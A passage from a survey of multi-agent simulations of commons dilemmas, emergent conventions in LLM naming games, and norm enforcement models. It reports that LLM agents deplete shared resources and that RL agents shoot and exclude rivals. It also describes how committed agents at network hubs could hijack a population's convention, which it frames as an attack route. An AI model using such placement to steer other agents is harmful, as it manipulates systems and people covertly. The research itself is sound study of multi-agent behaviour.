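The simplest closed environment is a table like the one for the Prisoner's Dilemma. To put the fishery in a table, suppose that each fisher decides once whether to ask for 10 or 20 tons every month for a year, and that the fishers share any shortfall in proportion to what they asked for. If a fisher's four neighbours all ask for 10, the fisher gets 120 tons by also asking for 10, but only about 53 by asking for 20, because the lake is empty after three months. If one neighbour asks for 20, however, the fisher gets about 27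 tons by asking for 10 and about 37 by asking for 20. Asking for 10 is best only if everybody else does too, so the game is a kind of Stag Hunt.

Now suppose that the fishers choose between 10 and 20 tons for one month only, with four months to go, and afterwards keep the lake at whatever level results. Taking 20 earns a fisher an extra 10 tons now but reduces every fisher's later catch by 8 tons, whatever the others do. Each fisher therefore gains 2 tons by taking 20, but if all five do so, they get 20 tons each instead of 50. This table is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The lake is the same in both cases, and only the experimenter's list of strategies has changed.

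With a payoff table, a researcher can find every equilibrium exactly and see why it is one. But a table can't represent how fish are spread across a lake, and its agents can carry out any strategy perfectly as soon as they choose it. Perolat and colleagues add that tables give little weight to trial-and-error learning, which is central to their own model.

### Grid worlds

Perolat and colleagues placed a common-pool resource on a two-dimensional map, where 12 agents collect apples. Apples regrow faster when more of them remain nearby. If no others remain within two squares, an apple never grows back during that episode, which lasts 1,000 steps. The chance of regrowth per step is 1% with one or two apples nearby, 5% with three or four, and 10% with more. An agent sees 20 squares ahead and 10 to either side. It can step in four directions, turn left or right, stand still, or fire a beam that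 removes any agent it hits for 25 steps. The beam doesn't directly change anyone's reward, but an agent that is hit can't collect apples while it is removed, and the agent that fires loses time.

The agents learned independently, each for its own reward, and their society went through three phases. For about 900 episodes they learned to find apples, stopped using the beam and left the trees in good condition. Then they became so good at harvesting that they stripped the map early in each episode, and at the worst point they collected less than half as many apples as they had when they moved at random. After about 1,500 episodes they began to shoot one another to get the scarce apples. With so many agents out of play, the apples had time to regrow, and the total harvest rose slightly above its original level.

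The beam produced this recovery by lowering the number of harvesters, with little restraint involved. Similarly, five fishers who each catch 12 tons empty the lake, while four take only 48 tons in total, which is sustainable. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents used the apples much less sustainably.

In another version, only one agent could fire. It defended a small territory, harvested there sustainably and earned more than the rest, who exhausted the remaining land. When all the agents could fire, walls with a single entrance made territories easier to defend and rewards more unequal. On a map with one especially fertile region, the first agent to learn how to keep others out stayed ahead for the rest of training. Territories also appear in real fisheries and in laboratory games with people, so the model reproduces a known pattern, and it does so with agents that did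 not need a concept of property.

Perolat and colleagues then turned the grid world back into a payoff table. They varied the numbers of agents that did and did not use the beam, and plotted the average reward of each type in a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. Late in training, agents that used the beam earned more in every mixture, so the equilibrium was for everyone to use it. The group earned most when seven agents did not use it. The agents learned the strategies in this table, which a theorist would normally have to invent.

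In grid worlds, social behaviour takes skill. Köster and colleagues point out that to punish an offender, an agent must find it, get close and aim, and that it sometimes hits the wrong agent because it has not learned well enough. A modeller working with payoff tables has to add such mistakes as random noise. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) argues that the difficulty of learning to act sustainably may also matter for real resource policy.

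The results depend on details such as the shape of the map and the length of a time-out, and nobody can work out the equilibria by hand. Perolat and colleagues call their approach "reductionist". Their agents cannot bargain, seek consensus or appeal to an official, the usual ways people settle such problems. The experiment makes it plausible that trial and error alone can sometimes preserve a commons, though in this case the agents did so through violence and exclusion.

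### Testing agents among strangers

Agents that train together may adapt so closely to one another that they fail with unfamiliar agents. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduces a set of grid worlds to test for this. The substrate is the physical part of a world, including its map, objects and rules. Agents can practise there without limit but must discover the rules themselves. To test them, the experimenter adds a background population of agents that the trained ones have never met. The substrate and background population together form a scenario.

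Trained agents are tested in three ways. In resident mode they are the majority; for example, four fishers used to taking 10 tons meet a newcomer who takes 20. In visitor mode they are the minority, and often have to recognise and follow the local convention. In the universalisation test, copies of a single agent fill every place. A fisher who takes 20 tons may do well among others who take less, but five copies of that fisher empty the lake in a month.

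The substrates include several versions of the apple commons, including one with rooms that a single agent can defend and one where defence takes two agents. In another substrate, Clean Up, berries stop growing if nobody cleans a river, so the dilemma involves maintaining a resource as well as taking from it. In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) expanded the collection to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios, and allowed players to have different roles with different abilities. They view training as a chance for agents to form an "artificial civil society" with its own conventions, norms and institutions.

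Leibo and colleagues found that agents trained to maximise the group's total reward often did worse with unfamiliar agents than those trained to maximise their own reward. A high total in training is therefore poor evidence that agents will cooperate elsewhere. The test is also biased against groups with a fixed division of labour, because it draws each trained agent independently. It may draw five cleaners and no harvesters, who will score badly even if the original group worked well as a team.

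### Worlds described in language

An agent in a grid world can take only the actions the programmer has provided. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) introduced Concordia, a software library for building worlds where agents can attempt any action they can describe. For example, an agent playing a fisher might write that she will go out before dawn, catch fifteen tons and report only eight.

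Concordia stores each agent's experiences as text. At every turn, a language model summarises the relevant memories and information such as the agent's plans and finances, then generates the agent's next action. The design follows a theory that people act by asking what kind of situation they are in, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in such a situation. Another agent, the game master, acts like the narrator in a game such as Dungeons & Dragons. It decides whether the action is possible and what happens as a result, then writes what each agent observes. It also tracks "grounded" variables, quantities such as money or fish that have to stay consistent. Ordinary equations can govern these variables, so an experimenter can use the fishery equation in a Concordia world.

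GovSim lies between this and a payoff table. Its agents privately submit how many tons to catch, see everyone's catch, and then talk freely. *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (2024) compares reinforcement learning with a Concordia-style model in simulated economies.

Agents that use language can make promises, excuses and threats and propose rules without anyone programming them to, but they also bring in whatever the model absorbed from its training text. Vezhnevets and colleagues warn that just asking a language model to play the Prisoner's Dilemma is not a valid experiment, because its training text includes countless papers about the game. Many researchers try to avoid this problem by presenting the same incentives in a new story. Language models may also reproduce stereotypes of a group instead of how its members behave, and small changes of wording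 can alter their answers. Piatti and colleagues saw such an effect when they presented their fishery equation as a pasture or a polluted river, both of which the models managed less well than the fishery. Vezhnevets and colleagues recommend varying the details that should not matter, but add that this can't replace a comparison with real people.

Scoring is also harder. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest with five such worlds, including a strike, a round of haggling and an alliance between two villages. The paper defines the game without a reward function. The designers decided beforehand which strategies counted as cooperative, and built situations in which an agent does well only by finding gains for both sides. All 25 teams used the same small model, Gemma 2,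 and could change only the program around it. The average score was 0.426, where 0 is the lowest possible score in each scenario and 1 is the highest. Several participants said that their agents had done much better in the practice scenarios, so tuning agents too closely to those scenarios may explain part of the shortfall.

### One river, four models

The choice between these levels can determine whether a simulated community survives. *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (Shi, Frantz and colleagues, 2025) models nine households along the Amu Darya, a river in Central Asia. Upstream farmers draw water first, and the rest flows into a lake with fish. Every version of the model uses the same equations for the river, crops and fish, and differs only in how the farmers make decisions.

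Farmers who followed fixed rules of thumb kept the community going for a hundred simulated years, though some households did better than others. Farmers played by a language model behaved selfishly, and downstream households fell into debt. The outcome was worse when the language model first reduced the situation to a table with "high" and "low" water use and then chose from it, because even when it chose "low" it always irrigated at least one field, including for households already in debt. In the fourth version, an expert wrote the payoffs and an exact solver found the equilibrium. All but the three households furthest upstream were in debt within ten years, but every household prospered when water use was taxed.

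Shi and colleagues also told the language models to be altruistic, but the poorest household still ended in debt every time. They conclude that changing payoffs is more effective than changing prompts. The comparison is uneven, because they tried the tax only with the exact solver. The household's debt may be due as much to the language models' weaker arithmetic as to the lack of a tax.

### Measuring the outcome

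When an agent plays alone, its total reward shows how well it is doing. In a group, rising skill can lower everyone's reward, as it did among the apple trees. Perolat and colleagues therefore track four quantities:

- efficiency, the total reward of all agents per step;
- equality, which is 1 when all agents earn the same;
- sustainability, the average time at which agents collect rewards, which is early if they exhaust the resource;
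- peace, the average number of agents not in a time-out.

They calculate equality from the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. If *R*ⁱ is agent *i*'s total reward, the formula is

*E* = 1 − ΣᵢΣⱼ |*R*ⁱ − *R*ʲ| / (2*N* Σᵢ *R*ⁱ).

The double sum adds up the differences between all pairs of agents. Piatti and colleagues use the same formula for the fishery, and count how many months the stock lasts. Their efficiency is the total catch as a share of what the group would get by taking 50 tons every month, which over a year is 600. Four possible years show why they need all three:

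| What the fishers do | Total catch | Efficiency | Equality | Months survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each takes 10 tons every month | 600 | 100% | 1.00 | 12 |
| Each takes 12 tons until the lake is empty | 160 | 27% | 1.00 | 3 |
| One takes 20 tons in the first month, then all take 8 | 500 | 83% | 0.98 | 12 |
| One keeps the others out and takes 50 tons every month | 600 | 100% | 0.20 | 12 |

If efficiency and survival are the only measures, a lake with one owner and four hungry neighbours scores as well as a lake that all five share.

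The definitions of outcome measures need careful reading. Piatti and colleagues also report over-usage, the share of catches above the sustainable limit. Taken literally, their formula compares one fisher's catch with the limit for the whole group, so five fishers could empty the lake with 12 tons each and over-usage would still be zero. Rehm counts a run as a success if the community lasts 12 rounds and nobody starves, even if the agents exiled some members. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) still reports GovSim's original measures, which helps with comparisons but keeps their quirks.

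Melting Pot's main measure is the average reward of the agents under test. The total reward of all agents would not work across the whole collection of games, because it is always zero in purely competitive ones. Agapiou and colleagues suggest also recording how the background population fares, as a sign of how the trained agents might affect people.

### Comparison with a social planner

A low total could mean that the agents failed or that the environment allowed nothing better. To tell which, researchers can calculate the total under a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who controls every agent and wants the best result for the group. In the 12-month fishery, the planner takes 50 tons a month for 11 months and all 100 in the last, for a total of 650. Piatti and colleagues' figure of 600 counts only 50 tons for the last month.

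Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, built this comparison into an experiment. Four copies of a language model play households that share a store of electricity. The store refills by *rS*(1 − *S*/*K*) per round, where *S* is its current level, *K* its capacity and *r* its renewal rate. Like the lake, it renews fastest when half full. The households can draw on the store, contribute to it or reduce their own consumption. Each has instructions to keep its own supply going for as long as possible. The prompt includes a warning that heavy use can reduce capacity for everyone, but no instruction to cooperate. The households cannot communicate. They also do not know that the run ends after 24 rounds, so they cannot reason backwards from the last round.

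The households together need 11 kilowatt-hours per round from the store. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied only the renewal rate, letting the store replace at most 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kilowatt-hours per round. They measured the "reserve gap", the average shortfall below the half-full level at the end of each round. Three models, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3, kept the gap at or near 0 as long as renewal could cover demand. Their average gaps were between 0.13 and 0.36 at 10 kilowatt-hours, and between 0.39 and 0.58 at 9.17. In the scarcest condition, 29 of 30 runs ended with the store practically empty. The households then had to take electricity from the public grid, more than nine tenths of it in the second half of the run.

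The planner kept the gap at 0 in every condition, which shows that the households could have avoided running out. It was limited to simple policies, in which each household always contributes, saves and requests the same fractions, so it may have missed better ones.

A second benchmark, the "open access" calculation, assumes that each household selfishly maximises its own discounted payoff, taking the others' policies as given. These households also preserved the store when γ was 0.95, but ran it down when γ was 0.90, with gaps of 0.36 and 0.58 in the two scarce conditions, close to the worst of the language models. Selfishness alone therefore does not explain the result, since patient selfish households would have done better.

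Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say the language models behave like "impatient optimisers", but do not claim to have measured a discount factor in them. Poor planning, a misunderstanding of how the store renews or a failure to coordinate would produce the same behaviour. More reasoning effort reduced Gemini's gap in the scarcest condition from 0.46 to 0.10, but made no significant difference to the other two.

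## Conventions that arise without a leader

A convention is the easiest social structure to reproduce in a closed environment because, unlike many norms, it lasts without punishment. The experimenter only has to give the agents a problem with several equally good solutions and see whether they settle on the same one. The usual problem is the naming game, which the computer scientist Luc Steels introduced in 1995.

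### The naming game

In the version that researchers now use with language models, each round has four steps:

1. A program draws two agents at random from the population.
2. Each agent picks a name from a list without seeing the other's choice.
3. If the names match, both agents gain points. If not, both lose points.
4. Each agent records the two names and the result in its memory, which holds only its last few rounds.

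No agent sees what the rest of the population is doing or earns anything for general agreement.

Suppose four agents, A to D, choose between the names Q and M. Each remembers three rounds and picks the name its partners used most often, or the most recent one if there is a tie. An agent with an empty memory picks at random.

| Round | Pair | Names chosen | Result | What the pair will choose next |
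|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | Q and Q | Match | A: Q, B: Q |
| 2 | C and D | M and Q | No match | C: Q, D: M |
| 3 | A and D | Q and M | No match | A: M, D: Q |
| 4 | B and C | Q and Q | Match | B: Q, C: Q |
| 5 | A and B | M and Q | No match | A: Q, B: Q |

All four agents will now choose Q, and every later round will be a match. If A and B had both happened to pick M in round 1, the same pairings would have left everyone on M. Memory also affects the outcome. B meets an M in round 5 but keeps Q, because two of the three partners it remembers used Q. If the agents remembered only one round, two agents that failed to match would swap names, and neither name would ever become more common.

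In an older version, one agent speaks and the other listens. The speaker says a name from its own inventory, or invents one if the inventory is empty. A listener that lacks the name adds it. If the listener already has the name, both agents delete all their others. De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, let a language model decide whether the listener accepts the name, which introduces two kinds of mistake. If π is the chance that the listener accepts a name it has, and φ the chance that it accepts a name it lacks, their theory predicts that the population moves towards agreement when

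3π − 2φ − 1 > 0.

A perfect listener (π = 1, φ = 0) gives 2, while a listener that accepts everything gives 0, and then nothing moves the population toward agreement. In populations of up to 150 agents, three small models usually reached agreement. But when one of them, Phi-3, gave its least random answers, about seven names were still in use after 90,000 rounds.

### Language models that agree on a letter

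The best-known experiment with language models is by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. They built each population from copies of one model, either Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 or Llama 3.1, or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the standard set-up, 24 agents chose among ten letters and remembered their last five rounds. Two agents who picked the same letter each gained 100 points, and two who picked different letters each lost 50. In the prompt, the researchers described a 100-round game between two players and asked which letter Player 1 should pick to maximise its own total. They did not mention a population or say that partners would change.

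Every population came to use a single letter, and all but the Llama 2 populations did so by population round 15. If a population round means as many pairings as there are agents, as in the group's later papers, 15 rounds would be 360 pairings, or about 30 turns per agent. Llama 3 populations also reached agreement with 200 agents, and with all 26 letters to choose from.

Ashery and colleagues shuffled the list of letters for each agent every time. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), a replication that tested twelve models, shows why this was necessary. With a fixed list, agents running on five of the models matched in each of the first twenty rounds, always on the first name in the list. They didn't need to learn from one another because each was already inclined to pick the first item. With shuffled lists, agents on the same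 five models took between 75 and 129 rounds to agree. They still settled on the same name as with the fixed list, so a shared preference probably contributed to the agreement.

### Preferences that appear only in groups

All the letters are equally good, so each should win about equally often, but some won far more than others. In one case the reason was simple: given the whole alphabet, single Llama 3 agents strongly preferred A, and so did the populations. Ashery and colleagues then gave the agents only Q and M, between which single agents were close to neutral on their first move. The populations still favoured M:

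| Model | Single agents choosing M first | Runs that ended on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias. The evidence for it is very strong for the three Llama models but weak for Claude, because a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as Claude's 26 to 14 about 8% of the time.

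The bias comes from how agents respond to a mixed history. Llama 3.1 agents almost always repeated a name after a match and switched after a mismatch, and they still showed no preference on their second choice, but differences appeared on the third. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, returned to M 85% of the time, while an agent with the reverse history returned to Q only 45% of the time. M therefore gained a small lead, which made matches on M more common and increased the lead further.

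So the single agents did have a preference, but a test with an empty memory could not detect it. Showing one agent invented histories can reveal it, and the same group later did this systematically. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) reduced the game to two words and recorded how likely a model was to choose each word given each possible memory. Each round has four possible outcomes, so a memory of up to five rounds has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible states. The researchers stored these probabilities and could then simulate thousands of agents without running the model again.

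The word pairs came from a collection of social stereotypes. Interaction could strengthen or reverse a single agent's preference, or create one where it had none. For example, single Llama 3.1 agents favoured "straight" over "gay", but populations of six or more favoured "gay". The winning word became more predictable as the population grew. Above a certain size, the same word won every time the population reached agreement. This size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words.

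Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, offers an explanation for the effect of size. Let *x* be the probabilities that a listener gives to the possible names, and *y* the name it hears, written as a list with 1 for that name and 0 for the others. The listener then changes its probabilities to

*x*(new) = (1 − α)*x* + α*y*,

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how fast it adapts. A speaker that is equally inclined towards two names can still say only one of them, so each message pushes the listener to one side. In a small population these random pushes can decide the winner. In a large one they mostly cancel out, and even a weak preference prevails. When Tanaka had GPT-4o agents choose between "Dog" and "Cat", the winner varied among groups of eight, but groups of 800 consistently chose "Cat".

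If the results are predictable, the agents may not have formed a convention at all. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) proposes three tests for a shared regularity. Behaviour must become more uniform, the uniformity must depend on agents' power to affect what others have at stake, and similar populations must be able to settle on different outcomes. The original naming game passes all three, though it passes the third only weakly because of the collective bias. Populations above the critical size fail the third test.

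Under a looser definition, a convention is a practice that each agent follows because the others do. One case in the table fails even this definition. When every Llama 3.1 agent remembered only successful rounds on Q, the population still switched to M, so universal use of Q was not enough to keep the agents using it.

### Committed minorities

A convention that nobody planned may still be deliberately overturned. To measure how hard this is, Ashery and colleagues filled every agent's memory with successful rounds on one name, then added agents that always played the other. The critical mass is the smallest share of these committed agents that makes the rest of the population switch. In most of the tests, the switch had to happen within 30 population rounds.

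As the last two columns of the table show, a single committed agent in a population of 48 (2%) could overturn the name Q among Llama 3 agents, while overturning the name M among Llama 2 agents took 16 of 24 (67%), a majority. The name that populations preferred was usually harder to overturn. These figures are rough because they come from ten runs per condition, or three for Llama 3. A comparable experiment with people found a critical mass of about 25%.

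Claude's figure of 5 in 24 is near the human one, but this may be a coincidence. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* estimated a critical mass for seven models, and none of the estimates fell in the 21–25% range it gives for humans. Two models switched at 20%, and five needed at least 30%. Two other models did not switch at any share of committed agents tested.

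The position of the committed agents also matters, because in most real systems each agent interacts with only some of the others. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) used the stored probabilities from the earlier study to simulate 10,000 agents on networks where a few hubs had many connections. The median critical mass was 3% when the committed agents occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they had the fewest connections. Hubs take part in more rounds, so a committed agent there influences more partners. An attacker who controls well-placed agents would not need to hack the others or send them false information.

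### Networks and mixed populations

Networks can also prevent general agreement. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, gave each of 16 agents three fixed neighbours and ran the game 432 times with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The ten letters available to the agents showed no first-move bias in 2,000 trials. Neighbours soon chose the same letter most of the time, but several letters often survived in different parts of the network. Agents that linked two of these parts did worst because they received conflicting signals.

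A longer memory made this fragmentation worse. In networks without tight clusters, the final share of matches fell from 99.6% when agents remembered two rounds to 85.2% when they remembered ten. Old rounds kept influencing agents after their neighbours had changed their choices. The agents' behaviour was closer to predicting a partner's choice from recent rounds, as in the worked example, than to repeating whatever had earned the most points.

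A similar process may occur outside the laboratory. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) attributes deployed agents' shared writing habits to copying from the page they were working on. This copying made each page internally consistent but different from other pages.

The pattern of who can meet whom can even change which name wins. In Passaro and colleagues' populations of 10,000 simulated GPT-4o agents, "she" always beat "he" when any agent could meet any other, but "he" won 95% of the time when each agent had only four fixed neighbours. Such reversals occurred in only 2 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement.

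The agents in each of these populations were all copies of one model, whereas deployed agents will often run on different models. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports naming games with models from seven families, in which the stronger model's convention took over. The suggested reason is that larger models follow the majority in their memory more strictly. An agent that has seen three Qs and two Ms might then choose Q nearly every time, while a weaker model switches between the two and gives its partners a less consistent signal. Whoever supplies the agents that choose most consistently could set the convention for everyone else without intending to.

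### Did the models recognise the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, dispute that the agreement in Ashery and colleagues' experiment was spontaneous. In one of their two objections, they say that the experiment's code contains a rule from the older naming game that makes agents delete all other names after a match. This rule would make further matches on the same name more likely by construction.

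Their main objection is data leakage, which occurs when a model has already seen the material it is tested on. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about coordination games, so the agents may have recognised the game and reproduced its known outcome. To check, Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models, ten times each. They asked whether it resembled a known theory, what a player should do after a match, and how the game would "converge globally". Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating the name. Fewer, though still many, correctly predicted the final outcome.

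This shows that the knowledge was available, but a model that can name a theory on request doesn't necessarily use it when asked only for a letter. The last question also gives away part of the answer by assuming that the game converges.

*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) defends the deletion rule as a standard part of the naming game. It adds that the rule treats all names alike, so it cannot explain why M beats Q. The group's own results provide a stronger answer, because the Llama 3.1 agents that switched to M had only Q in their memories and so were not restricted to names they had kept. The formal description in Flint and colleagues' follow-up also has no deletion rule, and agents only forget their oldest round.

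The most convincing reply to Barrie and Törnberg's data leakage objection is that no name in the game is correct. A model may know that matching is rewarded, but that gives it no reason to prefer M, and the literature on coordination games gives no reason why different models should favour different words. The objection therefore does not account for the collective bias.

The reply also argues that the models misunderstood the situation. Flint Ashery and colleagues asked several models whether they faced one player or a whole population, and every answer was one player. The models recommended sticking to the first name that worked, but if all agents did this, different pairs would get stuck on different names. So the agents were not following a plan to get the whole population to agree. They could still have learned a simpler rule in training, such as following recent partners, and the worked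 example shows that such a rule can be enough for a population to settle on one name.

Flint Ashery and colleagues also argue that agents acting out a known result would not give in to a committed minority. That the agents did give in rules out a fixed script, but a player who understands coordination games would switch too after meeting enough partners who use another name. The Llama 3.1 population that abandoned Q is better evidence, because its agents remembered only successful rounds, and the standard advice, which the models themselves gave, is to repeat a successful choice.

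The reply also argues more generally that a model may recognise a game and still take the prompt literally, though it concedes that this is hard to test. It adds that language models do not always reproduce what they have read, since they play the Prisoner's Dilemma differently from both typical humans and perfectly rational players. However, that is a different game, so the result provides little evidence about this one.

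Part of the disagreement is about the word "emergent". Ashery's group calls a convention emergent if it arises from local interactions without a central authority, wherever the agents got their individual rules, and the experiment meets this standard. Barrie and Törnberg want to know whether the agents organised themselves as people do or drew on text about people in their training data. General agreement among the agents is not enough to settle this, because very simple rules also produce it. Anagnou and Salge add that the prompt supplied the payoffs, so the experiment does not show which conventions language models would form without that incentive.

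Two later experiments bear on whether agents need knowledge of human games to form conventions. Tanaka removed the rewards from the game, and 24 GPT-4o agents still agreed on one of three labels. They didn't need to recognise the payoffs, though they may have recognised the task of naming something together. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) uses neural networks that learn to communicate about images from scratch, without human text. The ten agents developed a largely shared language when all of them both spoke and listened. When some only spoke and others only listened, they communicated just as successfully, but the listeners learned a separate language for each speaker. Conventions can therefore arise without any knowledge of human games, at least when agents take both roles, but this does not show where a language model gets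 its rule.

Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a new game, but admit that one of scientific interest would be hard to find. They see strict control over the training data as the only alternative. The most direct test would be to train two models on the same text, except with all discussion of coordination games removed for one of them, and have populations of each play the naming game. If both populations reached agreement equally fast, the agents would not need to have read about such games to do so.

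An easier test would change the scoring so that the textbook advice fails. The experimenter could award points for a match only if neither agent had used that name in its previous round, and leave this rule out of the prompt. Agents that relied on the textbook advice would keep repeating successful names and losing points, while agents that learned from their own results would start to vary the names they used.

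## Norms upheld by punishment

Unlike the conventions of the naming game, a cooperative norm lasts only if agents are willing to punish those who break it. Punishing takes time, effort or points that the agents could have used for themselves.

### The second-order free rider

The political scientist Robert Axelrod modelled this problem in 1986 with a population of 20 simple programs. In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt his model and ran it far longer than was possible on 1980s computers.

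In each round, every agent gets one chance to defect. If it defects, it gains 3 points and each of the other 19 agents loses 1. Before deciding, the agent learns *S*, the probability that any one of the others will see the defection. *S* varies at random between 0 and 1. An agent that sees a defection can give up 2 points to make the defector lose 9.

Two inherited traits, boldness and vengefulness, determine what an agent does. It defects whenever its boldness is greater than *S*, and its vengefulness is the chance that it punishes a defection it sees. After four rounds, agents that scored well above average leave two copies of themselves, those that scored well below average leave none, and the rest leave one. The copies occasionally mutate.

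Suppose first that every agent punishes every defection it sees. A defector gains 3 points and each of the others loses 1, which puts the defector 4 points ahead. It then loses 9 points for each agent that sees it, or 171*S* on average, while each of the others loses an average of 2*S* by punishing. The defector stays ahead only if 4 is greater than 169*S*, which requires *S* to be below about 2.4%.

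Now suppose a mutant cooperates as much as the others but never punishes, which makes it a second-order free rider. It saves 2 points whenever it sees a defection, so it outscores the punishers. Its descendants multiply, and as punishment becomes rarer, bold agents start to outscore cautious ones. Galan and Izquierdo ran the model 1,000 times for up to a million generations and found that the norm almost always collapses.

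### Punishing those who do not punish

Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, a norm about enforcing norms. Agents can also spend 2 points to take 9 from anyone who saw a defection and did not punish it. Each of the 18 remaining agents notices the omission with the same probability *S*, and an agent's vengefulness applies equally to both kinds of punishment. If *S* is 50% and everyone else is fully vengeful, a witness who does not punish a defection saves 2 points but loses 81 on average. The norm became established in all five of Axelrod's runs of this game, each lasting 100 generations.

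Galan and Izquierdo let the game run longer. The norm was in place in almost all of their 1,000 runs after 100 generations, but it usually collapsed over a million generations.

They trace the collapse to the norm's own success. Once agents have become timid, they defect only when hardly anyone is likely to see them. If *S* is 1%, a witness who does not punish saves 2 points and loses only about 1.6 on average, so forgiving agents do better than vengeful ones. Defections may also stop for a while. All agents then score the same, and vengefulness can drift to a low level by chance before the next defector appears.

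This explains why the norm became more secure, surviving in almost all runs, when Galan and Izquierdo raised the reward for defecting from 3 points to 10. Agents still defected at somewhat higher values of *S*, which made it riskier for witnesses not to punish them, so vengefulness stayed high.

Other changes destroyed the norm. Under Axelrod's payoffs, an agent can gain at most 3 points a round by defecting but can lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish. Galan and Izquierdo cut the points that both the punisher and the punished agent lose in second-order punishment to a tenth, which they consider more realistic, and the norm soon collapsed. People may grumble at a colleague who comes late to a meeting, but they seldom grumble at those who didn't complain about it. The outcome also depended on the method of choosing which agents reproduce, which has little to do with norms.

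The metanorm also leaves room for agents that free ride by punishing defectors but not the witnesses who fail to punish them. Axelrod excluded such agents by giving each agent a single level of vengefulness for both tasks, and Galan and Izquierdo doubt that the norm could last without this link. Boyd and Richerson's 1992 model instead has "moralists", who punish defectors, those who fail to punish defectors, and those who fail to punish the non-punishers. Their paper is titled *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*, and Anagnou and Salge likewise note that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, regardless of its other consequences.

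### Lists of offences

The metanorms game has two stable states. In one, agents punish and seldom defect, and in the other they defect freely and never punish. Scholars who regard norms as equilibria would say that a society has the norm when it is in the first state.

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast divide a norm into a classification, which labels every action as punishable or not, and an enforcement scheme, which penalises agents for punishable actions. Köster and colleagues adopt this framework. Through most of history, enforcement has relied on third parties who volunteer. In medieval Iceland, for example, an official called the lawspeaker declared the rules, but private individuals had to enforce them.

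The two views are compatible, since a classification has no effect unless agents find it worthwhile to enforce and obey it, but they focus on different difficulties. Axelrod's agents all know what counts as an offence and differ only in how willing they are to punish it. In Hadfield and Weingast's account, a willing punisher must also know what the rest of the group considers punishable and whether others will join in.

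Dividing a norm in this way also lets a researcher fix the list of offences in an experiment and study only how agents learn to enforce it.

### Rules with no direct benefit

A list of offences may include harmless acts. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls a rule "silly" if obeying it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else, even if it means a lot to the people who follow it. The paper's main example comes from the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows, which they keep warm in smoke and decorate only with dark feathers. On nine hunting trips that ethnographers recorded, the men carried 402 arrows but used nine, and shot most of their game with a shotgun. The others mock one man who makes longer arrows with bright feathers, and he does not socialise with the rest of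 the village.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that silly rules help people judge whether their group still enforces the important ones. In their model, each interaction involves a potential offender, a victim and a bystander. Some group members always punish violations when they are bystanders, and the rest never do. Punishers lose a small payoff *c* per interaction by signaling their type, and the offender obeys the rule only if the bystander is a punisher. When the rule is important, the victim gains *R* if the offender obeys and loses *R* otherwise, but when it is silly, the victim's payoff is zero either way.

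Members know the rules but not what share of the group are punishers. Each member estimates this share as α/(α + β), where α and β are the numbers of punishers and non-punishers it has seen, each added to a starting value that represents its prior belief. If *p* is the true share and signalling is free, an important interaction is worth (2*p* − 1)*R* to the victim on average, so membership is worthwhile only if more than half of the group punishes. A member can quit at any time for a payoff of zero. It then learns nothing more about the group, so it never has a reason to return.

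Suppose that 80% of a group are punishers, but a rumour leads one member to estimate the share at 40%, as if it had seen four punishers and six non-punishers. It is then inclined to leave. If every rule is important, it can correct this estimate only by risking *R* each time it is the victim. If nine out of ten interactions involve silly rules, it will see about ten bystanders for every important interaction. Typically, eight of them will be punishers, which raises its estimate to 12/20, or 60%, and so it stays. In this model, the silly interactions are added to the important ones and do not delay them.

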